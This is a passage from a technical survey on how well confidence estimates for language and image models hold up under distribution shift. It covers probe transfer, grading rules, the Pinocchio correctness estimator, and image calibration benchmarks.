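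$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i(\theta \cdot h_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

The first part grows when the probe is confident and wrong, and the second keeps the weights small. The confidence in a new answer is $1/(1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot h + b)})$, so a score $\theta \cdot h + b$ of 2 gives 88% confidence and a score of −2 gives 12%.

A probe takes almost no extra compute to run, because the language model computes its internal states anyway. It also needs few labels. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough to get most of the benefit on familiar data.

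### Large losses on other tasks

Earlier papers reached opposite conclusions about whether probes transfer, partly because no two used the same set of unfamiliar datasets. For *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) therefore trained more than 2,000 probes under common conditions, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each probe normally had 1,800 training examples, whatever their source.

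Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), is a form of error ranking that allows for partly correct answers. It discards answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of the rest. If $A$ is the area under the resulting curve,

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

With areas of 0.89 for the probe, 0.80 for random order and 0.95 for perfect order, PRR is (0.89 − 0.80)/(0.95 − 0.80), or 0.6. A probe that does no better than random order scores 0, and a negative score means the probe tends to discard the better answers first.

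The table gives results for Llama, averaged over three datasets with short answers and three with long ones. "Nine other datasets" is a leave-one-out test, in which the training data cover both question answering and summarisation but not the test dataset.

| Source of confidence | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
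|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers: middle-layer probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Short answers: last-layer probe | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Short answers: model's own probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Long answers: middle-layer probe | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Long answers: model's own probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

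On short answers, the probe beat the model's own probability only when it had trained on the test dataset. It was already behind in the leave-one-out test, and Gemma's probes fell even further. A probe would have been most valuable on long answers, where the model's own probability was useless, but almost none of the probe's predictive power carried over.

The results don't follow the order of the columns. For short-answer questions, the only "same task" dataset was a set of medical questions, and training on it worked less well than training on summaries. Evidently, two datasets labelled as the same task can still differ in ways that affect how well a probe transfers between them.

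Layer choice had a modest effect on familiar data and a large one when the probe was trained on a different task. In a smaller version of the test, averaged over both models, a middle-layer probe scored 0.58 on familiar data and a last-layer probe scored 0.52. After training on a different task, they scored 0.25 and −0.05. One possible reason is that the last layer mainly represents which token comes next, which depends heavily on the format of the answer. Averaging the internal states over all the tokens of an answer also helped. After training on a different task, this method scored 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the last token alone. The two methods scored almost the same on familiar data, so testing only on familiar data would not reveal the advantage of averaging.

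Stacey and colleagues also built a hybrid that relies more on the model's own probability as an answer's internal states get further from the training data. For short answers from Llama, it scored 0.61 in the leave-one-out test and 0.57 in the three harder ones, the same as the model's own probability. On distant tasks, they found no way of using the probe that improved on that probability alone.

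### How the marking rule changes the result

Training and testing a probe both require judging which answers are correct. The results above use AlignScore, which uses a fine-tuned RoBERTa to score how well an answer agrees with the reference. Stacey and colleagues also tried GPT-5 as a judge. The next table gives PRR for Llama on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with answers of about 37 words.

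| Rule in training | Rule in testing | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

When AlignScore grades the answers in both training and testing, the leave-one-out probe performs close to chance. Changing only the grading rule used in testing raises the same probe's score to 0.32. When GPT-5 grades the answers in both stages, a probe trained only on summaries keeps two thirds of the score achieved on familiar data. The claim that probes fail on long answers therefore depends heavily on how the answers are graded.

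Some of the failure probably comes from AlignScore. Llama answered some PubMedQA questions with just yes or no, and AlignScore rated those answers low. A probe trained on these ratings may learn to recognise short answers instead of mistakes. But a probe trained and tested with GPT-5 could also learn GPT-5's biases, so its high score doesn't prove that it detects errors better.

The human checks favour the judge over AlignScore, but they are small. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of answers per dataset. On news summaries, agreement with the human preference was 0.52 for GPT-5 and 0.32 for AlignScore, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the margins of error overlap. Srey and colleagues compared right-or-wrong labels on 100 answers to science questions from the SciQ dataset. A Gemini judge agreed with a person on 94% of them, and AlignScore on 60%. AlignScore did better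 on SciQ in the pair comparison, where its agreement was 0.84. It probably ranks pairs of short answers well, but the usual cut-off of 0.5 is the wrong threshold for separating right answers from wrong ones.

When GPT-5 marked short answers, the middle-layer probe scored 0.48 after training on a different task, compared with 0.68 on familiar data. This drop is substantial, though smaller than the one measured with AlignScore.

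### Why a direction that works for trivia fails for arithmetic

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) offer a geometric explanation in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of internal states, and the probe assigns higher confidence to answers whose states lie further along it. If each task has its own direction, a probe trained on one task measures something irrelevant to another.

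Suppose a model's internal state has only two numbers, $(x, y)$. Right answers to trivia questions lie at $(1, 0)$ and wrong ones at $(-1, 0)$. Right answers in arithmetic lie at $(3, 1)$ and wrong ones at $(3, -1)$. A probe trained on trivia, with weights $(2, 0)$, gives right trivia answers 88% confidence and wrong ones 12%. In arithmetic, it gives every answer a score of 6, which means 99.8% confidence. It can't separate right arithmetic answers from wrong ones because they differ only in $y$, which it ignores, and it is far too confident in the wrong ones because $x$ is 3 for every answer.

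An arithmetic probe might have the weights $(0, 2)$, at right angles to the trivia probe's. Adding the two gives $(2, 2)$, which ranks the answers perfectly within each task but still gives wrong arithmetic answers 98% confidence. Training one probe on both tasks could instead produce $(2, 8)$. Wrong arithmetic answers would then score $6 - 8 = -2$, or 12% confidence, and trivia scores would stay the same. But if right answers in biology differed from wrong ones only in a third number, $z$, no combination of the first two probes would separate them.

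Azizian and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They trained linear probes on seven datasets and measured the cosine between the weights of each pair of probes, which is 1 when the weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Most of the cosines were below 0.5. Probes trained on three sets of general-knowledge questions worked on each other's questions, and the probes for two of those sets had a cosine above 0.7. The probes for biology and mathematics differed from the rest. Pairs of probes with similar directions transferred better, though similarity explained only about 35% of the variation in how much performance they lost.

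"Orthogonal" is a strong word for a cosine of 0.5, which is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size. Different weights can also produce similar predictions when many of the network's internal numbers rise and fall together. The study's main results come from the last layer and the last token, which Stacey and colleagues found to be fragile choices. A layer three quarters of the way through the network gave similar results, but the study didn't try the middle layer or averages over the whole answer.

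The tests on mixed data are better evidence. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. A mixture of 16 small networks, with a component that chose between them, did no better. The researchers then used labels from the seventh task, but only to choose the best combination of the six existing directions, and this also fell short. However, a single probe trained on all seven tasks came close to matching the seven specialised probes. One linear probe can therefore cover very different tasks, as long as its training data includes each of them.

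Poor transfer between tasks makes it hard to guarantee a limit on errors. Azizian and colleagues wanted a confidence cut-off that would accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on an unseen task. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A cautious method designed for several tasks reduced the average to 9%, but accepted only 24% of the right answers.

### What does carry over

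Results on the three general-knowledge datasets suggest that probes can transfer within a subject. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some further evidence in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. Their probes use only the question to predict what share of 100 attempts will be right. One set was trained on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 1983 to 2023 and tested on those from 2024 to 2026.

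Suppose a predictor gave every problem the same confidence, equal to the model's true average on the test. Its Brier scores, calculated from the paper's random baseline, would be 0.16, 0.11 and 0.12 for the three language models tested. The probes did better, with scores of 0.11, 0.06 and 0.10, so they did learn something about difficulty that held for later years. On GPQA's science questions, the probes were trained on 348 examples and tested on 198 others from the same collection. Two of the three did worse than the constant predictor, so staying within a subject evidently isn't enough when there are few labeled examples.

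Probes may also transfer better when given less input. Srey and colleagues compared 19 kinds of input on seven datasets, which they grouped by format into short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. The table gives AUROC for three of these inputs. The first column averages over five language models, and the other two cover only the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

| What the probe sees | Same dataset | Other dataset, same format | Different format |
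|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Share of attention on the question | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Three summary numbers ("internal variance") | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The first of the three summary numbers measures how much the internal state changes direction from layer to layer. It is zero if all the layers point the same way, and 0.29 for two layers at right angles. The second measures how widely the layers' states spread out, and the third is the entropy of the predicted tokens. A probe with only these three inputs can learn little about where a particular task lies among thousands of dimensions. It is somewhat less accurate on familiar data, but its accuracy barely drops when the format changes.

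Summarising the internal states doesn't always help, though. Another summary, which measures how far an answer's states lie from those of correct training answers, scored 0.46 on different formats, slightly worse than guessing. With Gemma 3, several summaries again held up better than the raw states, but their ranking changed considerably. When Srey and colleagues applied probes trained on the seven benchmarks to factual claims in longer texts about people, books and landmarks, the best were competitive with measures that need no training, but in some subjects they were close to chance.

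### Pinocchio

The most favourable results come from a separate model rather than a probe of the answering model. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a question and an answer, with any images, and predict whether the answer is right. It can therefore assess commercial models whose internal states aren't available. It was trained on about 32,000 answers from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 20 benchmarks.

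On new questions from those benchmarks, Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.86. The best low-compute alternative, which combined a model's stated confidence with the length of its answer, reached 0.65. Hayes and colleagues then retrained the estimator four times, each time leaving out five benchmarks. AUROC averaged 0.875 on the excluded benchmarks, nearly the same as the 0.877 on the included ones.

These scores measure something different from those in the probe studies, so the apparently opposite results don't necessarily conflict. Stacey et al. and Azizian et al. rank answers within one dataset at a time. Pinocchio's AUROC pools several benchmarks, some much harder than others, so an estimator can score well by recognising hard questions. Based on the accuracies in the paper, using each benchmark's average accuracy as the confidence for all its answers would give an AUROC of about 0.75 on the full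 test, well above the 0.65 of the best low-compute alternative.

The effect is even larger in one of the four retraining runs. That run excluded five benchmarks from training, including HLE, a set of very hard expert questions on which the models got 17% right, and MMMU, on which they got 88% right. Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.885, but predicting correctness from each benchmark's average accuracy alone would give about 0.80. The full version of Pinocchio, which trained on all five benchmarks, averaged only 0.75 when each was scored separately.

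Pinocchio does more than recognise hard questions. On 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong, its AUROC within a question averaged 0.73, which it could achieve only by using the content of the answers. But those questions came from familiar benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how much of this ability carries over to new benchmarks.

The training data also included benchmarks similar to the excluded ones. One run, for example, excluded MathVerse but kept two other sets of mathematics problems with images. This makes the test similar to the leave-one-out tests of probes and much easier than a change of task. A harder test involved judging whether generated images matched their descriptions. Pinocchio's AUROC fell to 0.74 on this task and rose to 0.95 after some training on it.

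Transfer to other models was good but less complete. AUROC averaged 0.814 on 13 models that had contributed no training answers, against 0.862 on those that had. The ranking of answers carried over better than the confidence levels. On four of the unseen models, the expected calibration error averaged 26 points, about twice the error on familiar models. 100 labelled answers were enough to reduce it to between 6 and 8 points.

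### Is breadth the explanation?

Pinocchio was trained on many benchmarks and several models, while most probes are trained on one or a few datasets. Probes may fail on new tasks because their training is too narrow, and some results support this. When Hayes and colleagues trained only on answers from four strong models, AUROC on 11 unseen models averaged 0.65. Adding answers from the weaker GPT-5-mini raised it to 0.78, and adding two more models raised it to 0.81. The GPT-5-mini answers increased the training data by only about a quarter, so quantity alone probably can't explain the jump to 0.78.

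But many of the unseen models were fairly weak, and GPT-5-mini may have helped because its mistakes resemble theirs. Similarity may also explain the gain that Kadavath and colleagues saw on school mathematics after training on more tasks, since the added tasks included arithmetic.

Stacey and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of more varied training data on its own, because they kept the number of examples fixed. On short-answer questions, replacing 1,800 chat summaries with 600 summaries from each of three datasets raised PRR from 0.32 to 0.35 for Llama and from 0.21 to 0.30 for Gemma. Repeated runs of a similar test varied by about 0.05, so Llama's gain could be noise. Training the middle-layer probe on four times as much data barely helped it on a different task. In the study by Azizian and colleagues, training on six other tasks helped less than training on the tested task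 itself.

These results suggest that adding datasets helps mainly when one of them resembles the test data, and that a broad collection helps because it is more likely to include such a dataset. If so, a few hundred labels from the intended task would be more useful to a developer than thousands from other tasks.

The estimators in this comparison also differ in both breadth and input, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Text has the same form in every task, while internal states from different tasks lie in different regions. A text-based estimator with 8 billion parameters may also have learned enough to check some answers itself. Srey and colleagues found a hint that much of a probe's performance comes from processing the text. When they passed finished claims through a different language model and probed its states, the results were sometimes as good as when they probed the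 model that wrote the claims.

One experiment could separate these explanations, and the Pinocchio and probe-robustness studies have both already used Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. It would train a middle-layer probe and a text reader on the same answers, marked by the same rule. The number of datasets would rise from one to three to nine or more, while the total number of examples stayed fixed. Each step would have two versions, one that included a dataset similar to the test dataset and one that didn't. AUROC would have to be measured within each test dataset, so that recognising a hard benchmark couldn't raise the score. The model's own probability would serve as the baseline.

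If breadth itself matters, both estimators should improve as training datasets are added, even when none resembles the test. If coverage matters, most of the improvement should appear only in the versions trained on a dataset similar to the test. If the text reader is well ahead even with a single training dataset, Pinocchio's success owes more to reading text than to breadth, and broader training may not help probes as much.

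## What experiments on images found, and where text differs

Comparisons between kinds of text tend to change several things at once, as the move from Quora questions to tweets did. With a photograph, researchers can increase the blur in small steps without changing what the picture shows.

Ovadia and colleagues used this approach in 2019 to compare ways of estimating confidence. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and on ImageNet, over a million photographs in a thousand classes. The classifiers were ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, which finds patterns by sliding small filters across an image. They tested the classifiers on 80 damaged versions of the test pictures, made by applying 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths each.

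The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE, in points, across the damaged versions. For example, an ordinary network's ECE on CIFAR-10 was above 28.8 points for a quarter of the damaged versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7 / 12.7 / 28.8 | 5.7 / 10.2 / 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 / 4.9 / 18.0 | 3.1 / 7.2 / 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1 / 3.4 / 17.4 | 1.7 / 4.3 / 10.9 |
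| Dropout before the last layer only | 6.9 / 13.6 / 29.2 | 3.4 / 7.1 / 12.3 |
| Random weights (variational inference) | 2.9 / 6.4 / 18.7 | no result |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.1 / 3.7 / 11.0 | 2.2 / 3.2 / 5.3 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as image corruption got stronger, with every method tested. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, helped less where calibration was worst. On CIFAR-10 it cut the lower quartile of calibration error by 61% and the upper quartile by 38%, and on ImageNet by 46% and 21%. The ensemble cut the upper quartile by 62% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on ImageNet.

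Ensembles did best overall, but dropout had a slightly lower median ECE on CIFAR-10 and a lower ECE on the easier versions of both datasets. Ensembles did better on the harder versions and had the best Brier score at every quartile. Their advantage didn't come just from having more parameters, since a single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of ten.

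The methods ranked differently on handwritten digits. The network with random weights was the least accurate on normal digits, but it had by far the best Brier score once Ovadia and colleagues rotated or moved the digits far enough. Its ECE on CIFAR-10 was only middling, and the researchers struggled to get the method to work on ImageNet.

### Older and newer networks

Ovadia and colleagues varied the method and mostly kept the network fixed. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues did the reverse, comparing 180 image models from 16 families. They tested the models on corrupted ImageNet photographs, a newly collected test set (ImageNet-V2), drawings and sculptures of the same kinds of objects (ImageNet-R), and photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them (ImageNet-A).

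The Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer were among the best-calibrated families. ViT cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. MLP-Mixer also works on patches and doesn't use convolutions. As corruption increased, the ECE of these two families rose more slowly than that of the others. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean photographs but better calibrated on corrupted ones, especially after temperature scaling.

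The amount of pretraining data made surprisingly little difference to calibration on clean ImageNet photographs. BiT is a family of ResNets pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smallest BiT had an ECE of 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points respectively, while a larger one had 2.72, 3.11 and 2.36, with no steady trend. The smallest of these collections is ImageNet itself, on which all the models were fine-tuned, so extra pretraining images seem to have done almost nothing for the smallest BiT's calibration, although they made the models more accurate. These figures don't measure the effect of more pretraining under shift.

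Pretraining for longer had a clearer effect. It lowered one BiT model's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised its ECE from 1.9 to 2.8 points. Because neither size nor pretraining explained the differences in calibration between model families, Minderer and colleagues suggested that architecture was a major cause. They didn't test this directly.

They also calculated whether accuracy or calibration matters more to someone who can refer doubtful pictures to an expert. They compared two BiT models, one 8 points more accurate and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model was the better choice at every referral rate up to 70%, so a small advantage in calibration evidently doesn't make up for that much lost accuracy.

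### Whether good calibration carries over

Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on familiar pictures usually doesn't predict good calibration on unfamiliar ones. Minderer and colleagues seem to disagree, since they found that the model families that were best calibrated on ImageNet were also best calibrated on the shifted sets. They pointed out that the earlier paper compared methods for improving calibration, while theirs compared architectures.

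A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a model is overconfident by $f$ points on familiar data, and a shift adds another $g$ points. If its errors all run in one direction,

$$\text{ECE under shift} \approx |f + g|$$

Temperature scaling is fitted to familiar data, so it nearly removes the calibration error there ($f$) but leaves much of the error that a shift adds ($g$). Two methods applied to one network can therefore have very different ECEs on familiar data even if neither handles a shift much better than the other. Architectures also differ in $g$, partly because some lose less accuracy under a shift. Minderer and colleagues found that ECE and error rate were strongly linked on shifted data. A low ECE on familiar data is therefore a better sign of reliability under a shift when it comes from a better network than when it comes from a correction fitted to that data.

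The same formula explains an apparent reversal of the usual pattern. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer image models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones. On clean ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4 points, while a ViT was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8. The newer models were underconfident, so $f$ was negative. As corruption increased, the newer models' ECE fell and the older models' ECE rose.

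On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 for the older ones. If each model was either overconfident throughout or underconfident throughout, those figures are also the sizes of $g$, and the two ranges overlap. The newer models improved on this mild shift more because of their initial calibration than because they handle unfamiliar photographs especially well.

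Minderer and colleagues had seen the same effect in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in their study that used label smoothing. Its ECE improved under shift before temperature scaling, but after scaling it got worse under shift, as in the other families. They then trained similar networks with different amounts of smoothing. Before scaling, the best amount depended on the strength of the corruption. After scaling, networks trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every strength. Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa results, where smoothing helped on HellaSWAG and hurt on familiar text, fit these findings well.

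Correcting underconfidence can therefore make calibration worse. At the two strongest levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points. After correction, the newer models still had lower ECE than the older ones, even on the difficult ImageNet-A photographs.

This advantage didn't fully carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned several of the models on pictures of skin lesions and then corrupted the test pictures. ECE rose along with the error rate for all of them, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Across four medical datasets, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, contrary to what Minderer and colleagues' results would suggest. Hekler and colleagues think the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar pictures, but they didn't train models to test that.

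### Image models on more realistic shifts

Artificial blur may not predict how calibration changes when a hospital buys a new scanner. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz and colleagues therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks and used real changes of scanner, tissue stain, patient population and camera location. Pretrained models were better calibrated, and one test indicated that this was because of the pretraining itself and not the models' size.

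By contrast, pretraining barely changed BiT's calibration. But an ImageNet classifier already learns from over a million labelled photographs, and BiT's calibration was measured on familiar images. Pretraining may help more when labelled images are scarcer or the test images are unfamiliar. Part of the gain in Brier score also came from better accuracy.

Roschewitz and colleagues got the best correction for a single model by fitting the temperature on familiar images plus about a tenth as many photographs of textures unrelated to the task. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks. Texture photographs have no correct label among the classes, so including them presumably raises the fitted temperature and lowers confidence generally. That would explain why the method sometimes made calibration on familiar images considerably worse. It also often hurt ensembles, whose averaged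 confidence is already lower.

Temperature scaling does not reduce calibration error under some shifts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested pretrained models on satellite images with simulated cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, one model's ECE was 40.0 points before scaling and 40.3 after. Ensembles helped somewhat but left large errors. A final layer designed to account for its own uncertainty roughly halved overconfidence while keeping accuracy similar.

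Vision-language models such as CLIP look much better calibrated on the standard tests. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, and it classifies a picture by choosing the caption that matches best. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average ECE of 3.9 points for untuned CLIP on the four usual shifted versions of ImageNet. Prompt tuning, which trains a few vectors that replace words in the captions, lowered this to 3.0, and the paper's own method to 2.0.

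CLIP was probably pretrained on plenty of drawings and artwork, so tests on such images may not be very unfamiliar to it. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), untuned CLIP's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 1.6 points on pictures of everyday objects to 9.1 on satellite images.

CLIP's confidence also depends heavily on how it converts similarity scores into probabilities. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that the raw scores give every label nearly the same probability, which makes the model severely underconfident. The paper corrects this by fitting a temperature on unlabelled test images so that CLIP's predictions match those of a classifier trained for the task. But that classifier tends to be somewhat overconfident under shift, so the matching can pass some of that error on to CLIP.

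All these models choose from a fixed list of labels or captions, so the results may not apply to assistants that write free-text answers about pictures.

### The same methods on both kinds of data

The fairest comparisons come from studies that use the same methods on images and text, although even these have to use a different network for each. In 2022, Tran and colleagues added similar components to ViT and T5: an efficient ensemble and a modified final layer. These cut ECE by roughly 3 points on shifted images, about as much as on shifted text.

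Size and pretraining looked more helpful in Tran and colleagues' image experiments than in the BiT results. Each larger ViT was better calibrated, and models pretrained on Google's JFT collection, with up to 4 billion images, did better than those pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-21K. But Tran and colleagues measured confidence without temperature scaling, used transformers instead of ResNets, and included shifted data, any of which could explain why their findings differ from those of Minderer and colleagues. In another analysis, a model's pretraining loss strongly predicted most of its other results, but not its calibration.

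Increasing T5's size improved its calibration less than the additions did, but size improved error ranking more on familiar text than on familiar images. On MNLI, AUROC rose from 0.76 for the smallest T5 to 0.86 for the largest, while on ImageNet it rose only from 0.87 to 0.88. Whether size helps more with images or text therefore depends on which property a study measures.

Images and text differ most sharply in how much ensembles help. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned convolutional networks to recognise animals, land use and treated cells, and a small version of BERT to rate product reviews and detect toxic comments. The test data reflected real changes such as new camera locations, later years and new reviewers. Ensembles were much more accurate and much better calibrated than single models on images, but brought almost no benefit on text.

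Like Xiao and colleagues, Seligmann and colleagues suspected the cause was that copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model stay too alike. That can't be the whole explanation, because averaging worked for the image networks even though those in each ensemble also shared a pretrained starting point and differed at first only in their last layers.

Ensembles do seem to help somewhat less when their members share a starting point. Tran and colleagues found that ensembles of ViTs did better on ImageNet when the members already differed in pretraining. Roschewitz and colleagues also built their successful ensembles from a pool that included different pretrained networks. Ensembles can still help on text. In Ovadia and colleagues' study, they did best on both images and text, and the text ensemble consisted of separately trained LSTMs. Seligmann and colleagues used only transformers for text and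 only convolutional networks for images, so their study can't separate the effect of the data from that of the network.

Other methods have had some success on both images and text. *Laplace Redux* (2021) tests a method that estimates uncertainty about a network's weights after ordinary training. The method was competitive with ensembles and temperature scaling on image and text datasets, especially under distribution shift. Seligmann and colleagues found it well calibrated on animal photographs but overconfident on the other image classification tasks. *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) reports gains from a redesigned transformer on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and on sentences with unfamiliar structures.

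### Images and text point by point

The text column draws mainly on the fine-tuned encoders that Desai and Durrett, Dan and Roth, and Xiao and colleagues tested.

| Question | Images | Text | Is the difference real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does calibration decay under shift? | Usually, though underconfident models can improve | Usually, though models trained with label smoothing can improve | No difference in direction; the speeds aren't comparable |
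| Do larger models do better? | Often slightly worse on familiar data, better on shifted data | The same | No |
| Does more pretraining help? | Having some helps on realistic shifts; results on having more conflict | BERT, with the least text, did worst on familiar data | Unclear, since the text models also differ in design |
| Do ensembles help? | Yes, often a great deal | Little for fine-tuned encoders | Yes for the models tested, but text may not be the cause |
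| Does temperature scaling hold up? | Well on familiar data, worse as the shift grows | The same | No |

The rates at which calibration worsens on images and text aren't comparable, partly because the tasks have different numbers of labels. Confidence on a two-label task can't fall below 50%, so a model that gets half its answers right can be overconfident by at most 50 points. ImageNet has a thousand labels, so confidence can fall almost to zero, and a classifier with 10% accuracy could be nearly perfectly calibrated or overconfident by 90 points. The same ECE can therefore be close to the worst possible result on a two-label task but fairly mild on ImageNet.

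Temperature scaling beat ensembles in Xiao and colleagues' text experiments but lost to them in Ovadia and colleagues' image experiments, mainly because of a difference in how well the ensembles did. Temperature scaling itself behaved much the same in both. A temperature fitted on SWAG slightly worsened BERT's calibration on HellaSWAG, just as one fitted on clear satellite images failed on cloudy ones. Methods that adjust the correction for each example, such as EUA-Cal for language models, try to avoid this weakness.

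In both images and text, shifts are easier to detect when the new inputs differ more from the familiar ones. Tran and colleagues' largest ViT separated CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.997, but its AUROC was only 0.83 for separating ImageNet objects from photographs of places. T5 scored 0.997 on requests from unrelated subjects and 0.89 on unfamiliar requests from familiar subjects.

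On unfamiliar images, a model's confidence can also stop indicating which predictions are likely to be wrong, as Ulmer and colleagues reported for Danish tweets. Tran and colleagues tested models for diagnosing eye disease on scans from a different country, made with different equipment. For every model, as they discarded the scans it was least confident about, accuracy on the rest rose at first and then fell. This didn't happen on scans from the original source.

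## Why images have been easier to study than text

Ovadia and colleagues took their damaged photographs from a public set of corruptions that comes in five strengths. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models on such photographs in 2021, and Hekler and colleagues used them in 2025 and Xie and colleagues in 2026, so researchers can compare methods and networks across years. No test for text is as widely shared. Researchers may have neglected text, or it may be harder to experiment on. The complaint that text is understudied may also be out of date, since there are now many papers on language models' uncertainty.

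### Two complaints from 2022

Ulmer and colleagues wrote in 2022 that many studies had examined uncertainty on images and tabular data, but that the quality of uncertainty estimates had been little studied for language. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues also wrote, in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (2022), that most work on the uncertainty of deep networks used image classification and that language had attracted little attention.

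Neither paper counted studies, and researchers have a reason to describe their own subject as neglected. Research on text was behind research on images, but both papers cite earlier work on text. Vazhentsev and colleagues list four papers from 2020 and 2021 on detecting unfamiliar text. Ulmer and colleagues list Desai and Durrett, Dan and Roth, and a benchmark of uncertainty methods for text classification.

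Vazhentsev and colleagues responded to the neglect of text by testing how well uncertainty finds mistakes in sentence classification and named entity recognition. Their study added a lot to what was known about uncertainty on text. But the test data always came from the same dataset as the training data, so the study added almost nothing about distribution shift, and more attention to text evidently doesn't produce tests of shift by itself.

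### What a graded test can find

Hekler and colleagues tested recalibration on images corrupted at graded strengths, so they could see where it stopped helping. It helped the newer image models at the two mildest strengths, but every method they tried did harm at the two strongest. A study with only one shifted test set could have found either result and reported it as general.

Ovadia and colleagues also ran a graded test on non-image data. Their model predicted whether a user clicked on an online advertisement, using a dataset of 37 million records with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features each. They shifted the data by replacing each category with a random new one at a set probability. Ensembles had the best Brier score over most of the range, but dropout did better once the probability passed 60%. The test works because altering a record doesn't change whether the user clicked.

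Random changes damage the meaning of text more easily than that of images. If 60% of the words in a film review were replaced at random, there would be no opinion left to classify. Even a one-letter change can reverse the label, as when "The film is not worth seeing" becomes "The film is now worth seeing". Changing one pixel in a photograph of a dog does not affect its label.

Researchers who want to be sure of the correct answer therefore change very little of the text. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tests how confidence in 11 language models responds to small changes in the instructions, such as replacing "answer the question" with "provide an answer to the question". It keeps the questions unchanged to avoid making them ambiguous. This is a useful test of stability, but it shows little about how confidence holds up on unfamiliar text.

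Rewording a question also creates measurement problems. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a Qwen model about 1,500 facts, with two phrasings for each. They measured its confidence by the agreement among 16 sampled answers, and this differed by 16 points on average between phrasings. But if a model gives an answer half the time, two sets of 16 samples will differ by about 14 points on average from sampling alone, even when the wording is the same.

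With a few kinds of text, researchers can make larger changes and still know the correct answer. In arithmetic, a program can swap the numbers in a problem and recompute the result. Translating a mathematics problem doesn't change its answer, and Zollo and colleagues used this to build four splits by language group, such as Romance against non-Romance languages, and ran each in both directions. He, Chen and Zhu tested graded changes by hiding 15%, 30% and 50% of the words, but they measured how well RoBERTa guesses words, not how well it does a task.

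### Kinds of textual shift

Researchers who can't create a shift have to find one, usually by taking a second dataset, and then it is hard to say what has changed. The standard classification, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* sets out, starts from the probability of an input $x$ occurring with a label $y$:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

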